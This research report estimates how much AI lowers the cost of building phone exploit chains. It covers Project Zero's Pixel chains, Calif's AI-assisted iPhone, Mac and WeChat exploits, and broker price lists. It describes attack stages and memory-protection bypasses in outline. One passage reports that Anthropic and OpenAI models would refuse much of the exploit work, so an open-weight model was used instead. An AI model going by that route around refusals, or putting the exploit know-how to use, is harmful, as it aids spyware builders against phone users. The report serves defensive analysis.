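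Without a reliable test, false reports pile up. XBOW, an automated hacking system, reached first place on the US leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne in the first half of 2025. According to CERT-EU, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and programme owners had confirmed and resolved 130 of them. Some of the others may have been duplicates or still waiting for a decision rather than wrong, but somebody had to read them all. In April 2026 HackerOne stopped taking submissions to its programme for open-source software, because AI-generated reports, some genuine and some poor, had overwhelmed the people who check the reports and fix the bugs.

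Attackers who look for ready-made exploits have a similar problem. The security firm VulnCheck reviews exploit code published online, and Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common for prominent vulnerabilities. Many of the projects VulnCheck rejects contain no exploit code.

Models are fairly good at judging how serious a bug is. Security professionals hired by Anthropic checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But a severity rating doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the bug without a click. Apple's phrase "processing a maliciously crafted image" could mean a picture that the phone decodes on arrival or one that the owner has to open. To tell which, a researcher has to trace the path from the message to the faulty code and check which sandbox the code runs in.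 This can be hard even for specialists. When Calif wrote in September 2026 about an iOS bug that attackers had already used, it called the WhatsApp zero-click route to the bug only "possible".

### A zero-day that criminals probably built with AI

In May 2026 Google said it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped develop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several well-known criminal groups that were planning to use the exploit on a large scale. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

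The target was a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The exploit skipped the second step of a two-step login, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. The script was full of explanatory comments, followed a textbook layout and included a severity score that the model had made up. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, but had high confidence that they had used some model both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The script's style is better evidence that a model helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw, because somebody could find a flaw by hand and then ask a model to write the code.

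The case is weak evidence about phones. The tool's source code was public, and the flaw was an exception to the login rules that a developer had written into the code. The attackers didn't have to escape a sandbox or defeat memory protections. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that models are well suited to finding such flaws because they can detect when one part of the code contradicts the purpose of another. Phone exploit chains sometimes rely on logic flaws too, but those tend to lie in closed code and in the way several processes interact.

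Google has also seen state-backed groups use AI to research vulnerabilities. One, which Google calls UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and used it to look for vulnerabilities in router firmware. Another, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. The same report describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate the screen of a phone it already runs on, which doesn't give attackers a new way to break into a phone.

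### What it costs to find a bug

Published figures make bug finding look extremely cheap, but they measure different things:

| Search | Published cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, the successful run | Under $50 | One bug that crashes the machine remotely |
| OpenBSD, all 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | The same bug and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important bugs, exploitability mostly unstated |
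| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | About $152 per task | 54 vulnerabilities found by seven teams |

Carlini and colleagues themselves warn against the $50 figure, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $20,000 total for the whole search is fairer, but the worst bug the search found could only crash a machine, so none of the bugs would by itself let an attacker take control of one.

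The $152 comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code in four hours. It is the cost per task, not per confirmed bug. CERT-EU counts 18 "real" vulnerabilities separately from the other 54 vulnerabilities, which suggests that the organisers had planted those 54 for the contest.

None of these figures appears to include the labour of building the system and checking its output. Anthropic paid professionals to validate reports before sending them to software makers, and CERT-EU calls such checking labour-intensive even when the search is fast. An attacker doesn't have to report bugs to the maker, but still has to find out which ones work, and for phone bugs that also requires test devices or an artificial environment.

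If the OpenBSD search produced 40 findings, each one cost $500. If one finding in 200 were good enough for the first stage of a phone chain (an invented rate), each usable bug would cost $100,000 in computing, not counting the work of checking the other 199. That is 2,000 times the $50 headline figure, but far less than the €8 million Intellexa asked for a year of access. No published study gives the real rate for phones, so nobody outside the exploit trade can say what a zero-click bug found with AI costs.

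### From recorded bugs to exploited ones

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports the milestone. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 vulnerabilities with AI's help. If a fixed share of new bugs were useful to attackers, the number of exploited bugs should have risen about as quickly.

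AI had not found the bugs that zero-click chains need by the middle of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers were first seen exploiting 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published in that period. The ratio a year earlier was 1.9 per cent, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Compared with the previous six months, the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by only 10 per cent. Some of the 495 were published in earlier years, so the 1.4 per cent is not the share of 2026's bugs that attackers have used.

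Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities whose discovery was publicly credited to AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the overall ratio. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gave defenders access to Mythos Preview. Garrity could trace 126 of these findings to published CVEs and one to a real attack. Delay accounts for part of that gap, because makers need time to confirm and patch bugs before anyone publishes them.

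Other counts show a similar pattern. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that new high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities doubled in a year, to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, while newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities did rise, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. But *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google attributed the increase to attackers exploiting high-risk bugs more quickly, not to a surge in new zero-days. Google suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published exploits than search for unknown bugs.

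Garrity concludes that AI bug finding has been overhyped so far. This conclusion suits VulnCheck's business, which sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to ignore, but the figures are evidence against the idea that more bugs quickly lead to more attacks. The figures may change, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a vulnerability becomes public. The total may also be a poor guide to serious bugs. Epoch AI bases its analysis on reports from 21 organisations, including Apple, Google, Qualcomm and Samsung, to exclude noisy submissions from less reputable sources.

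The ratio is weak evidence either way about whether AI finds the bugs that zero-click chains need. A third of the vulnerabilities that Garrity counted as newly exploited were in systems for managing websites, many of them WordPress plugins, which criminals can attack in bulk. A spyware vendor uses its exploits on a small number of people and tries to leave no trace. While a zero-day stays secret, it has no CVE and isn't counted in either part of the ratio. AI could have doubled the number of zero-click bugs that spyware vendors hold without visibly changing any of these counts.

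## How much labour AI saves in building a chain

Expert teams using AI now finish single stages of an attack in days, while comparable stages have taken other experts weeks. In October 2026 Calif, which uses AI throughout its research, demonstrated full control of a current iPhone, apparently with one click by the victim. It has not announced a zero-click version of that attack, and no model is publicly known to have built a whole phone chain without experts. The time saved is hard to value because almost nobody publishes how long a chain took. One exception is Google Project Zero, which published the time it spent on its two-bug chain against the Pixel 9.

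### The work behind the Pixel 9 chain

The chain enters through the Dolby audio decoder and then takes over the kernel through BigWave, a driver that the decoder's sandbox can reach. (A driver is software that operates one piece of the phone's hardware.) Google Project Zero gives these times for each step:

| Step | Dolby decoder | BigWave driver |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 3 weeks, to study how data reaches the decoder and set up debugging tools | About 4 weeks, to build a tool for analysing drivers |
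| Finding the bug | Under 2 days | Under 1 day |
| Writing the exploit | 8 person-weeks | 3 weeks, for a basic version |

Finding the bugs took less than three days in total, which surprised the researchers. Preparing to search took seven weeks, but much of that work won't need repeating because the next project can use the same tools.

Writing the exploits took 11 weeks. The Dolby bug let an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory, but Android randomizes where it stores things in memory, and a zero-click attacker can't read those locations from the phone. The finished exploit still has to guess one value from 16 possibilities, according to Google Project Zero. A wrong guess crashes the decoder, which restarts about three seconds later, and the attacker can send the message again. The attack should usually succeed within a minute.

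Project Zero credits named researchers with finding both bugs, and its breakdown of the effort lists no labour saved by language models. If models did help, these figures already include the saving. The chain therefore gives a rough baseline for how long a few very good researchers need to build one.

The researchers would have needed longer if two of the Pixel 9's defences had worked. One is a filter that restricts what a program can ask the kernel to do. Android's public source code includes one for this decoder, and several other phones that Project Zero tested had it, but the Pixel 9 did not. The filter would have added at least one person-month of work. The other defence loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, but on Pixels the place is predictable because of a problem known since 2016, which Android and Linux developers had decided not to prioritise. Had it been fixed,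 the researchers would have needed about six more weeks, and they say they might have given up on the bug they were exploiting. Together, the two failures saved them at least ten weeks, almost as long as all the exploit writing took.

The same Dolby decoder runs on iPhones and Macs, but the researchers had not managed to exploit the bug there. Apple had compiled the decoder with an option that adds a check to stop the program from writing past the end of a block of memory. An attacker who wants an iPhone chain has to find a different way in, however quickly AI can write exploits.

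### A second chain for the Pixel 10

Project Zero later adapted the chain to the Pixel 10. The Dolby exploit needed modest changes, mostly new memory positions for that phone's version of the decoder. The kernel stage needed a new bug, because the Pixel 10 has no BigWave driver. The phone has another video driver from the same developers, and two researchers found a serious flaw in it after two hours of reading. The flaw let a program reach far more of the phone's memory than it should, including the kernel. Writing a full exploit took less than a day.

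The kernel stage took about seven weeks for the Pixel 9, including building the analysis tool, but little more than a day for the Pixel 10. Project Zero's account of the Pixel 10 work doesn't mention AI. The researchers knew where to look, and the bug was exceptionally easy to exploit. A team that used AI on a similar bug and finished in a day could easily attribute its speed to the model rather than to how easy the bug was to exploit.

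Google has caught attackers using 16 Android driver vulnerabilities since 2023, and Project Zero calls drivers a soft target.

### What the labour would cost

The Pixel 9 work took about 18.6 weeks, with seven weeks of preparation, three days of searching and 11 weeks of exploit writing. Assuming one researcher costs $8,000 a week in pay and overheads, or roughly $400,000 a year, the labour cost about $149,000. That is about 3 per cent of the roughly $5 million that the broker Crowdfense has offered for an Android zero-click chain. If both defences had worked, the chain would have taken ten more weeks, raising the labour cost to about $229,000, or 4.6 per cent of that price.

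On these figures, the seller would save only 3 per cent of the list price even if AI did all the work for free. This is probably both because most of the price pays for something other than this labour and because the labour total leaves out most of the work behind a sellable chain.

The breakdown also allows a rough estimate of how much labour AI could save by finding bugs alone. Preparation and searching took 41 per cent of the time, so if AI did all of this work, a first chain would take 41 per cent less labour. A team that already has its tools spends only about 5 per cent of its time on searching, so it would save very little unless AI also helped with the exploits.

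The total of 18.6 weeks doesn't include failed searches or the time Project Zero spent reviewing other audio decoders, with mixed results, before turning to Dolby. If a vendor abandoned four projects of the same size for each one that worked (an invented rate), each successful chain would require 93 weeks of labour in total. That labour would cost $744,000, or 15 per cent of the list price.

It also leaves out most of the work of making the chain reliable. The kernel exploit was a basic version, and the Dolby exploit crashes the decoder in 15 out of 16 attempts. Those crashes may leave traces for an investigator. If Dowd is right that making a chain reliable is often most of the work, a version fit for sale would take at least twice as long. Project Zero stopped once it had control of the kernel. A spyware vendor also needs the spyware itself and, for some customers, persistence, for which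 Intellexa charged €3 million extra.

### Other phones and the OEMpocalypse chains

A spyware customer can't choose which phone its target carries. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) explains why supporting many Android phones takes so much work, and describes a way to reduce it. Maar, a researcher at Calif, built three chains that give an ordinary Android app full control of the phone. One works on Samsung's flagships, another on many of Xiaomi's mid-range and flagship phones, and the third on recent flagships from Oppo, OnePlus and Realme. They could supply the later stages of a zero-click chain but not the first, because the attacker's code must already be running on the phone.

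A bug in the Linux code that all Android phones share could in principle be exploited on all of them, but each difference between phones can require separate work. Phones run different kernel versions, and manufacturers add their own changes. Even two models from one company can differ in memory size and number of processor cores, which affects how an exploit has to behave. Monthly updates may require further work.

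Maar instead attacked software that each manufacturer adds across much of its phone range, whatever the chip. He looked for a kind of bug in which a driver keeps access to a page of memory after the kernel has released that page for another use. Exploiting such a bug depends less on the details of each phone. Part of his code ran unchanged on kernel versions from 5.15 to 6.12. He developed the Samsung chain on a Galaxy S23 that let him look inside the kernel, then moved it to two S26 models that didn't allow this.

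Maar doesn't mention AI or say how long the chains took. In its announcement, Calif credits him with building the chain three times. He may have used AI, since Calif uses it widely, but OEMpocalypse isn't evidence that AI saved labour. It does show how much work an expert can avoid by choosing the right kind of bug.

The Samsung chain does not work on a Xiaomi phone, and a two-stage chain stops working when the manufacturer patches either of its bugs. Maar calls keeping the set of chains working "real ongoing work". He writes that none of his kernel bugs was subtle and that a focused review would probably have found them. AI should be good at finding similar bugs to replace those that are patched, as long as it can examine the manufacturer's drivers.

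### WeWorm's two days

Calif's WeChat worm is the closest public case to an AI-built first stage for a zero-click chain. Calif writes that its team, working with AI, found the bug and wrote the first working exploit in "about two days", then built the worm in another week. Calif adds that such a project used to take a larger team months, but gives no example for comparison.

Its dated timeline is less dramatic. Calif's AI found the bug on an unstated date in July 2026. The engineers learned of it on 23 July and reported it to Tencent, WeChat's owner, the next day. An account ban kept them off WeChat from 25 to 28 July. They finished the Android exploit on 30 July, the iPhone exploit on 2 August and the polished worm on 11 August.

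The first exploit therefore came a week after the engineers learned of the bug. "About two days" may be a fair count of working time around the ban, but it probably excludes any time the AI spent searching before 23 July. The finished worm came 12 days after the first exploit, not seven, although the team spent some of those days on the iPhone version.

Even 19 days is fast for exploits on two operating systems and a worm that spreads between them, but Calif doesn't say how many people worked on it. If three people worked full time (another invented number), they would have spent about eight person-weeks, the same as Project Zero spent on the Dolby exploit alone. Calif would then have produced considerably more with the same labour, though the two targets may not have been equally hard.

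WeWorm also does less than a full chain. It takes over the victim's WeChat account, which lets the attacker read and send messages and make calls, but controlling the whole phone requires further Android or iOS bugs. Calif says it has found and reported such bugs, but the published times don't appear to include that work. The attacker must also be on the victim's friend list, although Calif points out that an attacker could first hack one of the victim's friends. If the victim declines the call, the attacker has to try again later.

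These limits matter less to buyers who don't need a full chain. An agency that only wants a target's WeChat messages may need only an exploit for WeChat itself. It would then not have to pay for a kernel exploit, whether or not AI could make one cheaper.

### Getting past Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple designed Memory Integrity Enforcement to make the later stages of an iPhone exploit chain much harder. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* explains that the system builds on memory tagging, a technique from the chip designer Arm. The processor gives each piece of memory a tag and checks that any program using that memory has the matching tag. If a bug makes the program try to use a neighbouring piece with a different tag, the processor stops it. Apple spent five years on the system and included it in the A19 iPhone chip and the M5 Mac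 chip. According to Apple's own research, it disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including the leaked Coruna and DarkSword kits.

Project Zero notes that this defence would not have blocked the Dolby bug, because that decoder manages some of its memory itself. The defence would have made a kernel bug like BigWave's much less reliable to exploit. Pixels since the Pixel 8 have a similar feature, but Google leaves it off unless the owner turns on Advanced Protection.

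In spring 2026 Calif bypassed Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on a Mac. Calif says Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tools, and the team had a working exploit on 1 May. In *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) put the time from discovery to a polished exploit at about five days.

The exploit combines two bugs in the code that connects a Mac to network file servers. One lets a program on the Mac read leftover contents of kernel memory when the Mac connects to a malicious server. The other makes the kernel treat one type of data as another. Apple publishes the source code of both affected components, which makes them much easier for a model to search than most iPhone software.

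Calif used Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. The model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, and it helped throughout the exploit's development. It had more difficulty with the mitigation. Calif writes that bypassing the mitigation without human help "can be tricky" and that its experts contributed at this step. The team had already been exploring how to use AI to write exploits that survive memory tagging, so the five days don't include everything it had to learn. Few others could assemble the same team, since Blazakis had apparently just come from Apple.

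The exploit starts from an ordinary user account on the Mac and ends with full control, so it corresponds only to the last stage of a phone chain. Calif's five days of work are evidence that AI saves a lot of labour on that one difficult stage, but there is no record of the same team doing similar work without AI.

Researchers have also used AI against memory tagging on Android. In the 2025 conference talk *AI Accelerated Exploiting Compromising MTE Enabled Pixel from DSP Coprocessor*, Jheng and Pan described an attack on a Pixel with memory tagging switched on. The attack went through the driver for a signal-processing chip that had no public documentation, developer tools or earlier exploits. It also starts from an app.

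### An open-weight model tries the same bugs

After Apple fixed the Mac bugs, Calif published their details and challenged others to build an exploit from them. Humans, AI systems and mixed teams could take part. Entrants did not have to find the bugs themselves, so the challenge was a useful test of how much of Calif's result depended on its experts.

Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, describes an attempt with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. He ran it as an agent that could write programs, start and stop a test machine and study the crashes. The agent worked for 43 active hours over several days in late July and early August, and used about 8.8 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the computing would cost $44.

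The agent made real progress but did not get full control of the Mac. It built malicious file servers, gained limited ways to read and write kernel memory, and checked the writes by three independent methods. It worked out the kernel's position in memory after nine different restarts. It twice changed a setting that should switch off the Mac's checks on which programs may run, although the system became unstable afterwards.

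The agent's main obstacle was finding where certain data was in memory, which depended partly on luck because the necessary clues appeared after only some restarts. It spent about two days looking for a systematic solution before settling for restarting until the clues appeared.

Suiche says he did not steer the technical choices. He did tell the agent when an approach was a dead end, when to look at the crash logs and when to stop grinding, and his experience made that advice useful. The agent wrote the post, so its judgement that the remaining steps need no new insight is weak evidence. The test ran on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Its memory was less active than a real Mac's, which left the agent fewer clues. Some of the work might have been easier on a real M5 Mac, but the agent would also have faced the full hardware protection.

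The result is evidence against the claim that AI already lets less skilled attackers build such exploits. A model that anyone can download could not finish the job in about the time Calif took, even though it started with detailed descriptions of both bugs. Access to the strongest models is another barrier because, according to the post, models from Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused much of the work, while Kimi K3 did not.

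Calif had a working exploit in May, and Kimi K3 still fell short in August, but this gap is a poor measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills, because Calif had experts as well as a better model. Measuring the lag in months would require giving both models the same bugs and the same amount of human help. Even if the lag is short, a newcomer would still need the other stages of the chain and a way to test them on phones.

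### One-click attacks on current iPhones

Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents videos of the company's most complete iPhone attack, which it first showed on 16 October at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. One video is called "Signal 1-click", after the messaging app, and another shows an attack through iMessage. Calif doesn't say how many clicks the iMessage attack needs, but it would have had good reason to advertise a zero-click one. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that the attacks arrive as a PDF.

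According to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026), the attack worked on an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1 and gave the researchers full control that survived a restart. Nobody had publicly shown this kind of persistence on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. The attack was a full chain, and it also had to defeat several hardware protections.

AI models, including Anthropic's, helped with reverse engineering and debugging. Calif has not published the bugs, the hours spent or the names of the models. The demonstration shows that experts with AI can build a full chain for a current iPhone, but not how much labour AI saved. Spyware vendors have built iPhone chains without language models for years.

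In November Calif demonstrated an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often abuse. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* that the victim has to accept a PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing feature. By default an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts. Calif's Stefan Esser said that the app displaying the PDF uses Memory Integrity Enforcement only in Lockdown Mode, and that the team bypassed it. The attackers' code stayed on the phone after an update to iOS 27.2.

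Esser said Lockdown Mode can turn a zero-click exploit into a one-click exploit. Even a very good chain may therefore need the target to tap something if they use Lockdown Mode.

Rechsteiner also mentions that, according to a talk by the team, Calif has access to an unreleased "Cyber" model from OpenAI's Astra series and can use it to create zero-click to one-click attacks within a few hours. The claim is second-hand, and it's unclear what counts as an attack. It might include an exploit that takes over one messaging app, as WeWorm does. Building a full zero-click chain in a few hours would be a much larger advance than anything Calif has shown.

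Calif has reported similar speeds on Macs. In August it announced two exploits, made in four hours, that take full control of a Mac remotely without a login. WinFuture mentions that Calif used AI that month for an attack through screen sharing, probably the same work. A Mac service that accepts connections from strangers is a much more exposed target than an app sandbox on an iPhone.

Other teams have published less. In May the research group DARKNAVY took full control of the Exynos versions of Samsung's Galaxy S26 and S26 Plus, starting from an app. Android Authority reports that the group apparently used AI.

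### Porting and upkeep

AI may save more labour on keeping old exploits working than on writing new ones, because much of the upkeep starts from code that already runs. Adapting the Dolby exploit to the Pixel 10, for example, required a long list of new memory positions and some trial and error. A model can do such work without inventing a technique, and it can check each change by running the exploit.

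Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)*, from April 2026, offers some evidence. A researcher used Claude to take apart the first stage of Coruna, the leaked spyware kit for iOS 17. That stage attacks Safari and takes 12 steps to get from one missing check to reading and writing any of the browser's memory. Claude helped explain the exploit, adapted it to a Mac and wrote a variant. Apple had already patched the bug, so the result would not work on an updated phone. But the task resembles what an exploit vendor's staff do when a new phone model or software version disrupts an exploit whose bug still exists.

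When a patch removes the bug itself, the exploit vendor needs another bug and often a new exploit for it. The Pixel 10 work shows that this can take a day if the next bug is easy. On an iPhone, it could mean finding another way past Memory Integrity Enforcement. Even Calif's team needed its own expertise as well as a model to get past that protection.

No vendor has published how many hours it spends on maintenance, so suppose a chain takes 18.6 person-weeks to build and then six person-weeks a month to maintain. Over a year, maintenance would take 72 person-weeks, almost four-fifths of all the labour. If AI halved only the maintenance, the vendor would save 36 person-weeks, worth $288,000 at the same assumed rate. That is nearly twice what it would save if AI did all the work of building the original chain.

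## What brokers have offered since 2015

The longest public record of phone exploit prices is brokers' offers. The top offer for an iPhone chain rose from $500,000 in 2015 to $7 million in 2024, and two brokers have advertised $20 million for hacking a phone. If AI saves exploit teams a lot of labour, more teams should be able to sell chains, and brokers should eventually be able to offer less. Their listed prices have not clearly fallen, but that is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Nearly all of the rise came before language models could help much with exploits, and the one major list known to still be in use had the same top prices for iPhone and Android chains in May 2026 as in 2024.

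### Offers for phone chains, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Broker | Product | Top offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone, remote jailbreak | $500,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Android, full chain | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone or iPad with iOS 10, full access | $1.5 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | Android, similar exploit | $200,000 |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click chain with persistence | $2 million |
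| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, one-click chain | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android, full chain | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click chain with persistence | $2.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click chain with persistence | $2 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, top-tier exploits | $20 million |
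| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android, zero-click chain | $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by SMS or MMS | $9 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone, by SMS | $20 million |
| April–May 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone / Android, zero-click chain | $7 million / $5 million |

The products changed along with the prices. Zerodium, an American broker, published the first full price list in 2015. SecurityWeek reported that its top price was $500,000, for a "high quality" iOS exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of published and leaked prices, describes the product as a remote jailbreak, meaning an attack from a distance that removes Apple's restrictions on the phone. Neither description requires the attack to be zero-click. One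 team had also just won a separate six-week Zerodium contest, which offered up to $1 million for hacking iOS 9.

Some reports of these lists contain mistakes. *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015) gives the first iPhone price as $150,000. But when Zerodium tripled its offer the next year, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) gave the old price as $500,000, which matches SecurityWeek. A more important mistake is in *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (CERT-EU, 2019), which reports that Zerodium cut its price for a zero-click iPhone chain by $500,000, to $2 million, in September 2019. That price had been $2 million since January, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*. Zerodium's announcement, quoted in *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive* (Paganini, 2019), mentions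 a cut only for one-click iPhone attacks.

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, entered the market in 2018 with an offer of up to $3 million, which Apple World Today called the highest public price at the time. Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* gives the same maximum for 2019. In 2024 Crowdfense announced a larger programme with a total budget of $30 million, offering up to $9 million for zero-click chains sent by SMS or MMS, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

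*Edge Under Siege*, by TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, lists Crowdfense's prices as of April 2026. Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for an iPhone chain through iMessage and up to $5 million for an Android chain through WhatsApp or RCS, the newer standard for text messages. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* reported the same two maximums in May. TrendAI's table has no $9 million entry. Crowdfense may have dropped it, or TrendAI may have left it out. Either way, Vlcek is wrong to use $9 million as the price of an iOS chain, since Crowdfense attached that sum to a delivery method and listed iPhone chains at $7 million.

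*Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, cut its $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. If true, this would be by far the largest fall on record, and it would have come just as AI was improving at finding bugs. However, the headline of the article cited for this is about a new startup offering $20 million, so the cut needs better confirmation before it is used as evidence.

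### Adjusting the iPhone series for inflation

Inflation explains little of the rise. The US consumer price index averaged about 237 in 2015 and about 314 in 2024, so Zerodium's 2015 offer of $500,000 was worth $500,000 × 314 ÷ 237, or about $660,000 in 2024 dollars.

| Year | Broker | Top iPhone offer | Price index | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | 237 | $660,000 |
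| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | 240 | $1.96 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | 256 | $2.45 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | 314 | $7 million |

The offer rose 14-fold before adjusting for inflation and almost 11-fold after. But the series switches to a different broker before its last and largest jump, and the requirements for the exploit also became stricter. Crowdfense's own offers rose much less. Its $3 million offer from 2019 was worth about $3.7 million in 2024 dollars, so its top iPhone offer rose by about 90 per cent in real terms and its Android offer by about 36 per cent.

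Inflation also reduces the value of an unchanged offer. If inflation has averaged 3 per cent a year since 2024 (an assumed rate), Crowdfense's $7 million was worth about $6.6 million in 2024 dollars by 2026, or about 6 per cent less.

### Which brokers still trade

Of the four brokers, only Crowdfense was clearly in business in 2026. NDAY Security announced in a press release that its customers could get Crowdfense's feed of n-day vulnerabilities from the second quarter of that year. The announcement does not show that Crowdfense was buying phone exploit chains at its advertised prices.

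Zerodium has probably closed. A copy of its Wikipedia article hosted on PrivacyTools says it closed in 2025, but still describes the company in the present tense. This is weak evidence by itself, but TrendAI also treats Zerodium's prices as historical, and ForkLog writes that the company's $2.5 million maximum stopped being attractive once richer buyers arrived.

Many pages still quote Zerodium's 2019 list as current. Live in the Future, for example, uses it in a 2026 article about AI and the cost of finding exploits. The article notes that the prices have been roughly stable for years and attributes this to the months of expert labour an exploit takes, but a simpler explanation is that Zerodium stopped updating the list.

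Operation Zero's position is unclear. The US government sanctioned the company and its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, on 24 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero* reports that the company had acquired at least eight cyber tools made exclusively for the US government and its allies. So it did buy exploits, but its only publicly known purchase was for far less than $20 million. The sanctions make it risky for Americans and many others to deal with the company, but they don't stop it from buying exploits in Russia.

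Advanced Security Solutions, also in the United Arab Emirates, advertised $20 million less than a month after it was founded, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). It had no record of paying anyone. Dowd's prediction that a full chain would cost more than $10 million has therefore come true only in advertisements, from a sanctioned broker and a new one.

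### What an "up to" price promises

Dowd told Security Cryptography Whatever that the "up to" in a broker's list price refers to the best case, and that almost nothing offered to a broker matches it. A buyer offered a full chain for Android has to ask which makers' phones it works on, whether the attacker can identify the model before attacking, and what happens if the guess is wrong. A wrong guess could freeze the phone for five minutes, which the owner would notice. The route of attack matters too. An attack on the baseband, the part of a phone that handles the mobile signal, impresses researchers but may require a fake phone mast or a phone company's help, whereas an attack on iMessage may need only the target's Apple ID.

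Brokers' terms give them this discretion. Zerodium's payouts ranged from $2,000 to $2 million per submission under the terms Paganini quoted in 2019, depending on factors such as reliability, the versions covered, the mitigations bypassed and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards. Zerodium was also willing to pay more than its top price for exceptional work. Crowdfense's range in 2024 was wider, from $10,000 to $9 million, and it priced partial chains "proportionally", according to Security Affairs.

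Both brokers also barred researchers from selling the same exploit to anyone else or reporting it to the phone maker. The broker could share it with several customers. In 2015 Zerodium's customers paid subscriptions of at least $500,000 a year, according to Paganini. The list price is therefore what a researcher might receive, and the broker may collect several times that from its customers.

Sellers often have to wait for their money. Tsyrklevich (2015), who studied the leaked emails of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, found that buyers typically paid only after receiving and testing an exploit, so sellers had to trust them. Maor Shwartz, who founded a brokerage called Q-recon, explained his terms at the Black Hat security conference in 2019. Ellis reports that Q-recon paid no advance. The seller received a share once the buyer had validated the exploit, which took about two weeks,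 and the rest over three to six months. Q-recon's commission was 15 per cent on sales to governments and 17 per cent on sales to companies. Tsyrklevich also warned that exploit developers have an incentive to state high prices.

Under some contracts, the payments stop if the exploit stops working. Dowd said that this and the amount of maintenance the seller owes depend on what the seller has agreed to. Suppose a broker advertises $5 million but values a particular chain at $3 million because it covers only some phones. The broker pays 40 per cent after testing and the rest in six equal monthly instalments, which end if a patch breaks the chain. If that happens after three instalments, the seller gets $1.2 million plus $900,000, or 42 per cent of the advertised price. If AI helps phone makers find and patch the bug after one instalment, the seller gets only $1.5 million, though the advertised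 price is still $5 million.

### The reasons brokers gave

Brokers have mostly justified higher offers by saying that phones had become harder to hack. In 2016 Bekrar, Zerodium's founder, said that sophisticated exploits were about 7.5 times harder to achieve on iOS 10 than on Android. His top offers, $1.5 million for iOS 10 and $200,000 for Android, differed by the same factor. He may have based the prices on the difficulty, or estimated the difficulty from the prices.

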